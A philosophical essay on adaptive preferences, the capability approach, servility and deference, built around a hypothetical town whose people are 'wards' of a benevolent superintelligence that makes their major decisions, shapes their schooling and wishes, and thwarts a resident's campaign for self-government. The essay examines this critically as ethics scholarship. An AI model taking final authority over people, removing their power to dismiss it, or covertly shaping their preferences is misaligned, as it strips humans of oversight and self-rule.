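Familiarity does not explain everything. Boris's machine was also far more enjoyable than his real life, so people who chose it for him may have valued reality but valued pleasure more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online said that Boris should choose the real one. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that the participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Some may still have picked reality in case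 it mattered, since Boris would be just as happy either way.

People may also be attached to something better than habit. In his later survey, Weijers offered 140 people a place in a machine, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines, 68 per cent thought they should. So many of those who refuse to plug in probably don't want to leave their families, which is a good reason to stay.

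If judgements about whole lives lean this way, we should expect Edith to favour the council in her first year under the carer and to favour the carer thirty years later. Mill would say that her capacity for self-rule had died in between. But she might have changed her mind just because she had got used to the carer, and we cannot tell from her two answers which happened. Ruth's "I don't mind" and the visitor's disapproval are open to the same doubt.

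Weijers's example of Boris suggests a better way to choose judges. People could spend equal periods in a managed town and a self-governing one, make friends in both, and then say which would be better for a newcomer who had lived in neither. We would learn more from them than from Edith or Ruth. They would still have to forget which town they had grown up in, and if every town had a carer, the carers would have to agree to set up a town without one.

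## The capability approach and populations that are well provided for

Mill's judges compare two lives by saying which they prefer. Amartya Sen doubted that preferences or pleasures could show how well people are doing, and proposed looking at what they are able to do and be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture and developed it during the 1980s and 1990s. His examples are mostly people who are poor, ill or overworked. Ruth is none of these, so his argument does not obviously apply to her.

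### Cheerful and unable to get about

In his lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled man who cannot move easily and who gets less pleasure than other people from extra money. A utilitarian who wants the largest total of pleasure will give him less than his neighbours, because they get more pleasure from the money. A welfarist who wants everybody to be equally happy will give him more, because he is unhappy. John Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, so on his principle the man gets neither more nor less for being disabled.

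Now suppose the man is cheerful, perhaps because he delights in rainbows or expects a reward in the next life. The welfarist who wanted equal happiness no longer has a reason to help him. Yet most people would think he still needs help getting about, and Sen says this need has to be based on what he is unable to do, since it cannot be based on his mood or his income. Sen calls the ability he lacks a basic capability. Others include being able to meet one's nutritional needs and to take part in the social life of the community.

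Goods are a poor measure of well-being because people differ in what they can do with them. A man with a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease may eat more than his poorer neighbour and still be worse nourished. The same can be true of countries. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, notes that in 1984 South Africa had about seven times the income per head of China or Sri Lanka, but its life expectancy was only 54 years, compared with 69 in China and 70 in Sri Lanka.

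Satisfaction is a poor measure for a different reason. People with no hope of a better life often take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they cannot get, much like Elster's fox. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, adds that they may still value what they have learned to be happy without, like Breakey's wiser fox. He counts happiness as one valuable thing among several, and objects only to counting nothing else. He made the same case in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985).

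### What the widows said

The best-known evidence in that book is a health survey from Bengal. In 1944, the year after the great famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Sen reports that 48.5 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. For indifferent health alone, the figures were 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows.

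Subtracting leaves about 2.9 per cent of the widowers and 2.5 per cent of the widows who said they were actually ill. The two groups hardly differed on this clearer question, so nearly all of the gap came from the vaguer one. We would expect this if the widows had stopped thinking minor ailments worth mentioning. But they may also have understood the question differently. Sen (1987) reports in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* a common observation that a typical Indian rural woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. A widow who understood the question this way was not reporting that she was content. Under either explanation, a widow's answer would be a poor guide to her health.

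Sen found something similar when he compared Indian states in a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives were shorter and schools and clinics were much worse, reported the least. People probably learn to notice what is wrong with them through education and contact with doctors.

Later evidence is less favourable to Sen. In 2009 S. V. Subramanian and colleagues found in several national surveys that Indians with no schooling reported more illness than the best educated, the opposite of what Sen's argument suggests. In the National Sample Survey of 2004, illness was about 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers. Perhaps Indian widows had become more willing to complain since 1944. That would be consistent with Sen's view that such perceptions change, for instance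 when women take paid work or when their position becomes a political issue. But it also means we have to check whether a deprived group is under-reporting its troubles rather than assume that it is.

In the late 1990s the economist David Clark asked people in a poor South African village and in a township near Cape Town what a good life requires. They named things like jobs, housing, education and health, roughly as richer people would have. Clark and Mozaffar Qizilbash later asked people in poor South African communities what they considered essential for getting by, and again the answers did not look like those of people who had scaled down their wishes. Clark came to think that writers on adaptation had relied too much on a few striking examples.

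These results are compatible with the ones from Singur because the widows were describing their own health, while Clark's respondents were describing a good life in general. A woman can know that a good life includes a decent house and still say that she is managing well enough without one. This suggests that researchers measuring how people are doing should ask them what they value before asking whether they are satisfied.

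Surveying people about what they value might not work as well in Ruth's town. Poor South Africans could see that other people had houses and jobs, but nobody in the town has ever seen anyone overrule the carer, so the townspeople might not mention being able to do so.

### Functionings and capability sets

Sen calls the things that a person does or is her functionings. Being well nourished is one, and so is appearing in public without shame. A simplified version of the notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* shows how they relate to goods and to satisfaction. Let x be the goods that a person has, and let f be the way she uses them, which depends on things like her body, the climate and the society she lives in. Her functionings are then

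b = f(x)

and her satisfaction is h(b), where h describes how she reacts to the life she leads. Now let X be all the collections of goods she could get, and F all the ways she could use them. Her capability set is

Q = { f(x) : f in F, x in X }

In words, Q contains every combination of functionings that she could achieve, including the one she actually has.

If two people own identical bicycles and one of them cannot use his legs, they have the same goods but differ in what they manage to do. If the disabled man is cheerful, you couldn't tell from his goods or his satisfaction that he can't get about.

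People can also have the same b and different Q. In Sen's example, someone who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as someone who is starving in a famine, so their functionings are the same as far as nutrition goes. But only the person who is fasting could eat. Sen thinks that this is a difference in freedom and that it matters to how well off they are.

Standard economic theory does not account for such a difference. Sen points out that, under this theory, a consumer who lost every option except the one she would have chosen anyway would be exactly as well off as before.

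### Ruth and Nora

Suppose another superintelligence runs a town across the river from Ruth's, where Nora lives. Nora is also a ward, and her carer makes the decisions about building and public health. But it only advises people on where to live and how to educate their children, and it helps anyone who wants to leave. Nora has always taken its advice. She moved house in the same year as Ruth, and she too repairs violins and sings on Thursdays.

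| | Ruth | Nora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods, x | House, workshop, violins | The same |
| Functionings, b | Lives safely, works, sings, has friends | The same |
| Satisfaction, h(b) | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Capability set, Q | This life, with small variations in work, music and company | All of Ruth's options, plus refusing to move, choosing another school, and leaving town |

A satisfaction survey would give Ruth and Nora the same score, but a capability measure ranks Nora higher without our having to decide how much each option is worth. Under a rule that Sen calls dominance, one life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Nora's life is better by this rule because she has everything that Ruth has, and more options.

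This works only if options are valuable in themselves. The disabled man's case was easier because being unable to get about is plainly bad for him, whatever he says. Ruth is not ill, hungry or shut in, and she lacks only the chance to do things she does not want to do.

A welfarist could say that the example is unfair because Nora agreed to move, whereas Ruth just moved. Sen would accept this distinction, since fasting is choosing to go hungry when one could eat. If we describe functionings in this way, the two women's functionings differ, but their satisfaction scores are still the same.

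It is harder to answer a welfarist who says that not every extra option is worth having. Sen says it would be odd to think that a person choosing between bad, awful and gruesome alternatives is as free as one choosing between good, excellent and superb ones. So the value of an option depends partly on whether the person has reason to want it, and Ruth thinks her carer's choices are fine. To show that Nora's options would be valuable to Ruth too, we need to know what Ruth would value if she thought about it properly. Sen describes this as what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", which sounds a lot like an idealised preference. The capability approach therefore still faces the difficulties of working out what Ruth would want, but they arise when we weigh her options rather than when we ask how happy she is.

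Weights matter even more if we compare Ruth with someone in a poor town that governs itself. That person has more control and less safety, so the dominance rule cannot rank them. In *Equality of What?* Sen says that such rankings must rely partly on a society's conventions about what is important, so the results will vary with the culture. But the conventions of Ruth's town developed under the carer. If her neighbours set the weights, they might give control no weight at all.

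Sen's evidence also gives some support to carers. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose by between one and four years in most decades of the early twentieth century, but by six or seven years in the decades that included the two world wars. Sen attributes the improvement largely to the planned distribution of food and health care, which included extensive rationing in the Second World War. People had less choice in the shops, but more of them could expect to reach old age, and being able to avoid an early death is among the most important capabilities. A superintelligence that cured most diseases could greatly expand its wards' capability sets, even if it decided everything else for them.

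### Things that cannot make up for each other

Martha Nussbaum's version of the approach is less favourable to such a carer. In *Women and Human Development*, the book that describes Vasanti and Jayamma, she lists ten central capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens up to some threshold. Ruth does well on life, bodily health, emotions and play, but two other items on the list are more of a problem.

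Practical reason is the ability to form a conception of a good life and think critically about how to plan one's own. Nussbaum says it shapes all the other capabilities, since a person who eats well but has no part in planning her life is not living in a fully human way. Ruth has some of this capability, though Mill would say she has had too little practice using it on larger matters.

Control over one's environment has a material side, which includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others, and a political side, which is being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. Ruth might have the whole of the material side. Whether she has any of the political side depends on what counts as taking part effectively. Her carer listens to her, and may well listen more closely than a parliament does to one voter among millions, but the townspeople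 cannot remove it as voters can remove a parliament. It is hard to see how any ward could have this capability in full.

Nussbaum holds that more of one item on her list of central capabilities cannot make up for the lack of another. More violins, or a thousand years of good health, would not make up for a lack of political control. So by her standard a society of wards is not fully just, however rich it is.

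This does not show that Ruth would be better off elsewhere. People in a poor, violent democracy fall below the threshold for bodily health, and political control does not make up for that either. Nussbaum thinks any choice that leaves people below the threshold on some item involves a tragic loss. She can therefore condemn Ruth's town without saying that anyone should leave it for the poor democracy. Her view still gives the townspeople a reason to keep asking for political control, even if everything else is excellent.

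### Whose list is it?

Ruth may ask why a philosopher's list should count for more than her own opinion. Dale Dorsey, who defends a welfarist account of the basic minimum in his book *The Basic Minimum*, describes this problem as a dilemma in the chapter *Adaptive preferences* (2012). If we set the minimum that a society owes its members without regard to what they value, we may have to push them into lives they do not value. If we tie it to what they value, we have to accept values that poor circumstances and a lack of opportunity may have produced. Ruth's circumstances are not poor, but she has lacked opportunities, so the second problem still partly applies to her.

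Nussbaum answers that the list is of capabilities, not functionings. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, and a person with a vote may choose not to use it. If Ruth gets a vote and doesn't use it, her evenings will be the same as before.

This answer works better for food than for votes. If Ruth never uses the town's hospital, it makes no difference to her that other people do. But if the town can overrule the carer, her neighbours might close the choir's hall to save money while she is at practice, and she would have to live with the result. She cannot decline political control as she could decline a meal, because the control she declines goes to other people. A defender of Nussbaum can reply that the present arrangement isn't neutral either, because it gives Ruth what she wants and denies Tom the council he campaigned for, and he cannot opt out of the carer.

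Sen is more cautious than Nussbaum about lists. In his 2005 article *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he asks whether the approach needs a complete list, and objects to theorists fixing a single one in advance without public discussion. This is a good answer to the complaint that the list overrides people's judgement, provided people can discuss it freely. A carer could allow free discussion in Ruth's town, but it would have brought up everyone who took part, and it would not be bound by their conclusions.

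### Options on loan

Nora is the harder problem for Sen because she has many options and is still a ward. Her carer lets her refuse a house, choose a school and leave town. A more generous carer might give her more real opportunities than anyone alive today has, while keeping only the final say over her decisions.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen discusses a disabled woman who needs help to leave her house. In one case nobody helps her, and she cannot go out. In another, volunteers or a social security system always help her, and she can go out whenever she likes. In a third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Republicans would say that she is unfree in the first two cases, because when other people help her she depends on their goodwill. Sen thinks this overlooks the obvious and important difference that she can go out in the second case but not in the first. He regards the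 republican point as a useful addition to the capability approach but not a replacement for it.

Nora is in the position of the woman with volunteers. She can do the same things today whether she holds her options by right or because the carer allows them. Philip Pettit suggested in 2001 that options that depend on somebody's favour should not count as full capabilities. One could also discount such options for the chance that the helper will withdraw them. But a perfectly reliable carer would never do so, so the discount would be zero, and Nora would score as highly as a citizen who holds the same options by right.

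We can also register the difference by treating the power to dismiss the carer as an option in its own right, the one option that every ward lacks by definition, however many others she has. If we only count options, losing one out of thousands hardly matters. Nussbaum treats the loss as much more serious, because nothing else on her list can make up for it. So we can condemn generous wardship on the capability approach only if we give political control a special status, and a welfarist will ask why we should if Nora does not care about it.

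Sen's distinction between a person's well-being and her agency goals may help here. As Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes it, agency goals are whatever she has reason to pursue, including things that do her no good. Tom's council was partly such a goal, since he wanted the town to govern itself and not just to be more comfortable. A carer could raise Tom's well-being every year while making sure this goal failed. Someone who counts agency can say that Tom lost something, at least when he was twenty. It is less clear what they can say about Nora, who has no such goal.

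### Value after the wants are satisfied

Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the capability approach to a world with very advanced AI. Economists usually treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but Ruan argues that choices become unreliable evidence if the system that satisfies people's wants also helps to produce them. A platform can learn which moods keep people using it, and an AI assistant can follow a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to revise it. Such a system could become very good at satisfying wants it had created.

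In an August 2026 preprint, Ruan therefore defines the value of a system as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition also accounts for who gains and loses, and for ecological limits. Agency is part of the value, not just a means to it. People need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse or leave, change their goals, and help govern the systems that shape their choices. Gains cannot automatically compensate for falling below certain floors. For example, much more convenient entertainment should not offset the loss of a community's health or autonomy.

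Ruth's town would do badly on this account, because its people can neither refuse the larger decisions nor help to govern the carer. Nora's would do better, since she can refuse a house and leave, but its people would still have no part in governing their carer. Both carers might compare well with what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was war or famine, they have greatly expanded what people can do, and on Ruan's theory, that would have to count alongside the loss of agency.

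Ruan's proposal is conceptual, with no formula or empirical test, and leaves measurement for later work. It does not settle the dispute with a welfarist, who can agree that induced wants are poor evidence and still ask whether agency is good for people who do not miss it. Ruan's answer is mostly to build agency into the definition of value.

Ruan says that the people affected should help choose the dimensions, weights and floors, and that somebody independent should check the results. In Nora's town, the carer could hold meetings about the weights and publish everything it knew. The people could then set a floor for political control and find that the town was below it, but they would need the carer's permission to change anything.

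## Servility, the deferential wife and the duty of self-respect

Mill, Sen and Nussbaum each name something valuable that contented wards may lack. Another objection is that someone who is content to let another party run her life may be making a moral mistake about herself, even if she loses nothing by the arrangement.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991), first published in 1973. Hill asked whether there was any basis for the growing feeling that servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. The feeling is puzzling because, if submissive people sacrifice only their own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

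### Three people who never complain

Hill describes three characters. One, the Uncle Tom, named after the hero of Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel, is a black man who steps aside for white people, says nothing when less qualified white men take his job, and believes that the world owes him less because he is black. Another, the Self-Deprecator, has failed at most things and judges his failures accurately, but he concludes that he has no business objecting when strangers take advantage of him.

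The Deferential Wife is a standard example in philosophy. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and willingly moves to another city for his career. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett points out that many real women in unequal marriages are making the best of bad options, so philosophers who discuss the Deferential Wife have to stipulate that she is not doing the same.

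Most people feel that something is wrong in all three cases, but the obvious explanations don't fit. The wife is happy. She need not be wasting her talents, since she might be a superb pianist who plays whenever her husband asks, and plenty of people waste their talents without being servile. Her deference may have bad effects, such as making her husband more selfish, but the feeling that something is wrong would probably remain even if he were too good-natured to be spoiled. Ruth is also happy and uses her talents, and her deference does not spoil the carer.

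In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) sums up his diagnosis that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings. Some don't know that they are other people's equals, while others know it but value their equality less than they should, like a man who gives up a job he has a right to because he can't be bothered to write a letter.

Deferring is not servile in itself. A man who steps off the pavement because he fears a beating may fully understand his rights. So may a wife who moves for her husband's job because he moved for hers last time. Both know what they are giving up and have a good reason for it.

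Hill also answers the obvious defence of the husband, that his wife has consented. Consent can release others from their obligations, but Hill argues that it doesn't when people give it only because they underestimate their own moral status. So even if Ruth's "I don't mind" counted as consent, it would release the carer only if she knew what she was entitled to refuse.

### Why her own rights should matter to her

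If the wife respects everybody else's rights, why is it a moral failing to neglect her own? Hill's answer, which he develops from Kant, goes roughly like this:

1. Every person has certain basic moral rights, and has them equally.
2. Everyone ought to respect the moral law, which means caring about these rights and not just avoiding breaches of them.
3. A person's own rights are as much a part of the moral law as anyone else's.
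4. So a person who ignores her own rights, or gives them up for nothing, does not fully respect the moral law.

An election clerk might count everyone else's ballot carefully but throw away her own because she thinks it doesn't matter. She hasn't cheated anybody else, but she has misunderstood what an election is.

*The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (Stark 1997) sets out Kant's own reasons for thinking that persons have equal standing. Kant holds that the capacity to reason and set ends gives people an absolute worth, which he calls dignity, so nobody, including themselves, may treat them merely as a means. (Kant's dignity is a status people have whether or not they feel it, unlike Mill's sense of dignity, which is a feeling and a part of happiness.) Kant thought people disavow this dignity when they flatter, beg, kneel, run up debts they can't manage or accept favours they don't need.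 His view of favours may count against Ruth's town.

Many philosophers doubt that people can have duties to themselves. Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that such a duty would not bind you, because you could release yourself from it whenever you liked, just as a friend can release you from a debt of ten pounds. Hill grants that it is absurd to say that people could violate their own rights or owe themselves gratitude, but he suspects that the classic defenders of duties to oneself meant something else. He argues that people have a duty to respect morality, and that this duty covers Ruth's own rights because they are part of morality. She can't release herself from it because it isn't owed to her.

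This answers Singer but not the strict welfarist, who rejects the first two premises and sees rights as at best useful rules for making lives go better. On that view, the clerk's ballot matters only if it makes somebody's life better or worse. So Hill's argument can persuade only people who already believe in equal rights that "she doesn't mind" doesn't settle the matter.

### Nobody makes Ruth sit in the draught

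Even if we accept Hill's argument, we still need to know which right Ruth fails to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Andrea Westlund's comparison of the Deferential Wife to Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who is so selfless that she takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in the draught when there is one. Both women count their own interests for less than other people's, whereas Ruth and her carer both give Ruth's interests full weight.

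The carer listens to Ruth but does not let her make the decision. Garnett treats his toddler's wishes in the same spirit. When she wants to wear her red shoes, he gives the wish some weight because it is good for her to have some control over her shoes, but very little weight apart from that. He thinks that doing whatever she wanted regardless of her interests would be subservience, not love.

Adults usually expect to make their own decisions. A friend who thinks you are marrying the wrong man can argue with you, but he has to leave the decision to you even if he is right. If Ruth has a right to decide where she lives, she seems to undervalue it. Republicans such as Sparrow think that being at the carer's mercy wrongs her in any case. Hill's argument can't establish this, because it only explains what is wrong with neglecting a right that we already know the person has. So critics can't use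 Ruth's servility to show that wardship is wrong unless they first show that wardship denies her a right.

### Edith, Arthur and Ruth

Suppose Edith, a member of the old council, voted to hand the town over to the carer. She knew she had as much right to a say as anyone, and she gave it up because her street was dangerous and the council had failed for years to make it safe. By Hill's standard she was probably not servile. If she had voted the same way because meetings clashed with her card game, she might have been, since she would have valued her right too little.

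People who waive a right can usually insist on it next time, but Edith gave up the power to take hers back. Mill thought that nobody can sell himself into slavery in the name of liberty, because the sale ends the liberty that was the reason for letting him choose. Life under a kind carer is not slavery, and an emergency might justify even a permanent surrender, but Edith needed a better reason for that than for a ten-year trial. Garnett adds that someone can autonomously choose a deferential life, which he calls "ghost-written", and still have less autonomy once she is living it.

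Edith's friend Arthur voted with her, but for a different reason. He thinks humans have no more right to overrule a superintelligence than hens have to overrule a farmer. Arthur resembles the Self-Deprecator, who is right about his failings but wrong to think they entitle strangers to treat him badly. Arthur is right that the carer is much cleverer than he is, but that doesn't mean he has no standing to object. In Kant's view, people have dignity because they can reason and set ends at all, so a better reasoner does not have more of it.

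Arthur could make a better argument, that all humans are infants next to a superintelligence. Hill, in *Respect for Humanity*, gives infants as an example of people we should not trust with the full rights and responsibilities of mature, competent adults. The natural reply is that being competent means passing a threshold, so a woman who can manage her own life does not become incompetent when she meets someone far more intelligent. This seems right if adults have their rights because they can run their own lives. But there are also practical reasons to give adults the final say, since nobody else knows their circumstances as well and people with power over others tend to abuse it. These reasons concern human guardians and would be much weaker against a benevolent superintelligence. If they were the only reasons, Arthur would be right about his rights and would not be servile.

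We can suppose that Ruth has never considered the question because her school never raised it. On Hill's account she can still be servile, since being unaware of one's status is enough. Kant would have had trouble with her case because, as Stark shows, he treats every failure of self-respect as either deliberate or self-deceived, as when people belittle themselves to win favour or humble themselves to feel superior to anyone less humble. He has to say this because he thinks rational people necessarily see themselves as having absolute worth.

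Stark objects that people can sincerely believe that they are inferior. The society around the Deferential Wife has made inferiority part of her idea of what a wife is, and reflection alone may not change that. Stark also doesn't want to call her irrational, because that risks blaming the victim and because people have long justified pushing certain groups aside by calling them irrational. By contrast, *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two leading arguments for absolving such people of responsibility for their servility.

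Ruth has a better excuse than the deferential wife, who could see that her husband's wishes counted for more than hers. The paper *What's a Woman Worth?* describes one kind of self-respect as valuing oneself as the moral equal of every other person and being unwilling to put up with violations of one's rights. Ruth easily meets the first condition, because she rightly thinks she is as good as anybody in town. If she is mistaken, she is mistaken about everyone's standing at once, which is much harder to notice. "Servile" may be the wrong word for her, because it suggests that she grovels. If anyone is to blame, it is probably the carer, which decided what her school would teach.

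### Keeping one's own judgement

In 1985 Marilyn Friedman argued that the wife's deference threatens her moral integrity. A wife who takes her husband's word on everything also takes it on right and wrong, so she may help him do things she would have condemned if she had thought for herself. Baron (1985), in *Servility, critical deference and the deferential wife*, answered that a wife can defer critically, going along with what her husband wants while still checking that it isn't wrong, and refusing if it is. Freiman (2009), in *Why Be Immoral?*, extends a worry like Friedman's, arguing that servility is a common but neglected cause of wrongdoing. A welfarist can share this worry, because other people may suffer from what servile people do.

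Suppose the carer asks Ruth to guard the bridge and turn away travellers from a town with an infectious disease. If she does it without thinking, Friedman's objection applies to her, even if turning them away is right. If she has asked herself whether it is cruel, and knows roughly what she would refuse to do, she defers critically. A ward can do this, because Ruth can refuse to guard the bridge even if she has no power to open it. But she also has to be able to tell good orders from bad ones. The more the carer's reasoning exceeds hers, the fewer of its orders she can check, and a strange order from a benevolent carer might look just like one from a carer that had gone wrong.

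Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, asks whether a deferential person holds herself answerable for what she does. An answerable person feels she owes a reply when others fairly ask for her reasons, and she accepts that she may turn out to have no good ones. Some people who are proud of serving others meet this standard. Others defer so deeply that they treat every challenge as a question for someone else, and Westlund thinks deference undermines autonomy only in these cases. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, discusses Westlund's example of a wife who, when asked why she is moving to Minneapolis, can cite only her husband's wishes.

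Ruth did well by this standard when the visitor told her that her life was going badly, because she thought it over and answered for herself. If he had asked why she moved house, she might have had to say that the carer judged it best and that she didn't really know why. That sounds like the wife's answer. But Ruth could still explain why she goes along with the carer, for instance by saying that its decisions have turned out well as far as she can tell. People who take a doctor's advice can defend doing so in the same way.

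Westlund also considers people whose traditions give them few occasions to question their values. She thinks that someone who is open to challenge differs importantly from someone who isn't, even if nobody ever challenges either of them. So what matters is how Ruth would respond to a challenge, and the visitor gave us some evidence of that.

*Answerability*, a chapter critical of Westlund, argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which depends partly on a person's external circumstances. This criticism seems fair for wards. Ruth could give excellent reasons for everything she does and still be unable to stay in her house if the carer decided otherwise. The dissertation *Deep Deference, Autonomy, and The Deferential Wife* argues that even a woman who freely commits herself to deferring on everything should worry anyone who cares about autonomy.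 It recommends asking such women for their reasons and discussing those reasons with them, which is more or less what the visitor did.

### Deferring to a better judge

The Deferential Wife's husband probably knows no more than she does about where they should live. Ruth's carer does know more, and following a better judge usually seems sensible. In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more generally that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act more in line with the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. This seems to fit a benevolent superintelligence very well. But Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so the disagreement is partly about which matters those are.

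Garnett's account of deference helps to distinguish servility from good sense. On his definition, one person defers to another in the worrying way if she treats the fact that the other wants something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. A robber's threat gives his victim such a reason, but the deferential wife treats her husband's wishes this way without any threat. People who follow their doctors' advice are usually doing something different. Garnett imagines that his doctor recommends one medicine, but he sees an email on her screen showing that she has a grudge against him and thinks another would be better for him. If he wants to defer to her expertise, he should take the other medicine, because what matters is her judgement of his medical interests, not what she wants him to do.

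We could also ask whether Ruth defers to the carer's will or to its judgement. Suppose the carer told her that moving would make no difference to her or anybody else, but that it would like her to move. If she started packing, she would be deferring to its will. A benevolent carer wants what it judges best, so in ordinary life its will and judgement agree, and even Ruth may not know which she follows. Garnett accepts that relying too much on another's judgement can also undermine autonomy, though he doesn't try to say when.

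One way to draw that line is to separate facts from ends. The carer's decision that Ruth should move might rest on these judgements:

- Her street will probably flood within ten years.
- She would make new friends within a year of moving.
- Being safe from floods matters more than living next door to the friends she has.

Deferring on the first is no more servile than believing a weather forecast. The second is also a forecast, but it is about Ruth herself, and it may hurt her pride that someone else can predict her friendships better than she can. The third concerns what to care about, and Ruth could accept both forecasts and still prefer to stay and buy sandbags.

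A defender of the carer may say that it knows better about ends too. If an objective list theory of well-being is true, there may be a correct answer about how much friendship and safety matter, and the carer may be more likely to find it. It would then be odd to trust the carer about floods but not about ends. One reply is that Ruth can live by a forecast she doesn't understand without losing much, but if she takes someone else's word for what matters, she may spend her life pursuing things whose value she can't see. This counts against deferring to the carer about ends, but it may not always be decisive. A parent who has always been too strict might reasonably trust a wiser friend's view that being fair matters less than being kind, and come to see the point of it later.

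A stronger reply is that many questions about ends have no single correct answer. Nobody makes a mistake by caring more about the choir than the workshop, or by preferring an old house near friends to a dry one further away. When the reasons don't settle a choice, the carer has no expertise to offer. If it chooses for Ruth anyway, and she goes along because it has chosen, she is following its will, much as the wife follows her husband's.

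The carer could avoid this on most private matters by giving Ruth its forecasts and leaving the weighing to her, as Nora's carer does about where to live. That doesn't work as well for roads and schools, because her neighbours will weigh things differently and the town can only build one road. Somebody's ends have to give way, and Ruth could accept that hers sometimes will without thinking less of herself. But the carer knows no better than her neighbours which of several reasonable ends the town should prefer, so its superior judgement is no reason for them to leave that choice to it.

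## How can a deformed preference be told from an authentic one?

Ruth can give good reasons for going along with the carer, but they rest on wishes she acquired under its care. Anyone who discounts her wishes on that ground has to explain why the wishes of people who grew up elsewhere should count, since their circumstances shaped those wishes too. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin on this difficulty. He says we need a principle, not just a list of cases, for separating influences that subvert a person's judgement, such as hypnosis, from those that improve it.

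Philosophers have proposed procedural tests, which depend on how someone came to have a preference or whether she would endorse it on reflection, and substantive tests, which depend on what the preference is for. We could easily design a test that gives the answer we want about Ruth, so we should try each test on other people as well.

Edith, Ruth's grandmother, chose the carer after ten years on the council. Suppose she had also spent a year in a town with a carer and knew the handover was permanent. Hannah lives in a country with no superintelligence. She was born unable to walk, works as a translator, likes her life, and would turn down a cure. Owen, a cellist, spent his twenties auditioning for orchestras and never got a place. At thirty-three he decided hoping was making him miserable and set out to stop. He now teaches children and no longer wants an orchestra job, though he still thinks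 an orchestra is a wonderful place to work.

Edith, Hannah and Owen all seem to know their own minds. If one of them fails a test, that is some reason to think the test is too strict.

### How the wish came about

Elster's test follows from his explanation of the fox. A preference fails if being unable to get something changed what the person wants without her noticing. Owen passes because he knew what he was doing, and Edith passes because she chose between two towns she could have had. Hannah passes if she never longed to walk, and Ruth passes if she never wanted a say in the larger decisions, because neither would then have had any frustration to relieve. Tom, who came to dislike councils after the carer refused him one, fails.

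A stricter test that failed every preference a person formed without being aware of it would fail Ruth, but it would also fail nearly everyone else. Colburn points out that people do not consciously cultivate their hunger, or their wish to sleep at the end of the day. He also argues that Elster's account is circular. Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they are not autonomous, but he defines autonomy only as what is left after removing desires that arose in bad ways, so we would already have to know which ways are bad.

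John Christman proposed in 1991 judging a desire by the person's own attitude to its history. His main condition for autonomy with respect to a desire, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Christman added that nothing may have inhibited her self-reflection, and that the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

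Suppose the carer shows Ruth the file on her upbringing, including the carer's reasons for choosing her school, bedtime stories and violin. If she reads it and says she would have done much the same for a child of her own, she meets the main condition. Whether she meets the others depends on whether her school taught her to question things.

If Owen had noticed at twenty-five that his ambition was beginning to fade, he would have fought to keep it, but at forty he is glad that it went. He therefore fails a test based on what he would have resisted at the time but passes one based on what he thinks now. In Christman's later account, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) assesses, the test is whether a person would feel alienated from a trait when she reflects on how she came by it. Owen would not, but Tom might not either if he learned why he had gone off councils and was simply relieved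 to be rid of the subject.

Colburn's own test concerns hidden influence. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that people do not decide for themselves when the explanation of their commitments is covert, meaning that it is the right explanation only if it is hidden from them. His main example, taken from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think it is because ice cream is nice. They could not say "I want it only because of those frames" and go on wanting it in the same way. Likewise, the fox could not say that he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them.

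The technique itself need not be secret. Someone who learns about the frames may still want ice cream because the evening is hot, but then she has a reason of her own, and the frames no longer fully explain what she wants.

In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn connects the test directly to welfare. He proposes that "authentic" is a name for the preferences whose satisfaction makes a person's life go better, and that these are the preferences without covert explanations. A welfarist who accepts this must consider where Ruth's wishes came from, because if their explanation is covert, satisfying them does not improve her life.

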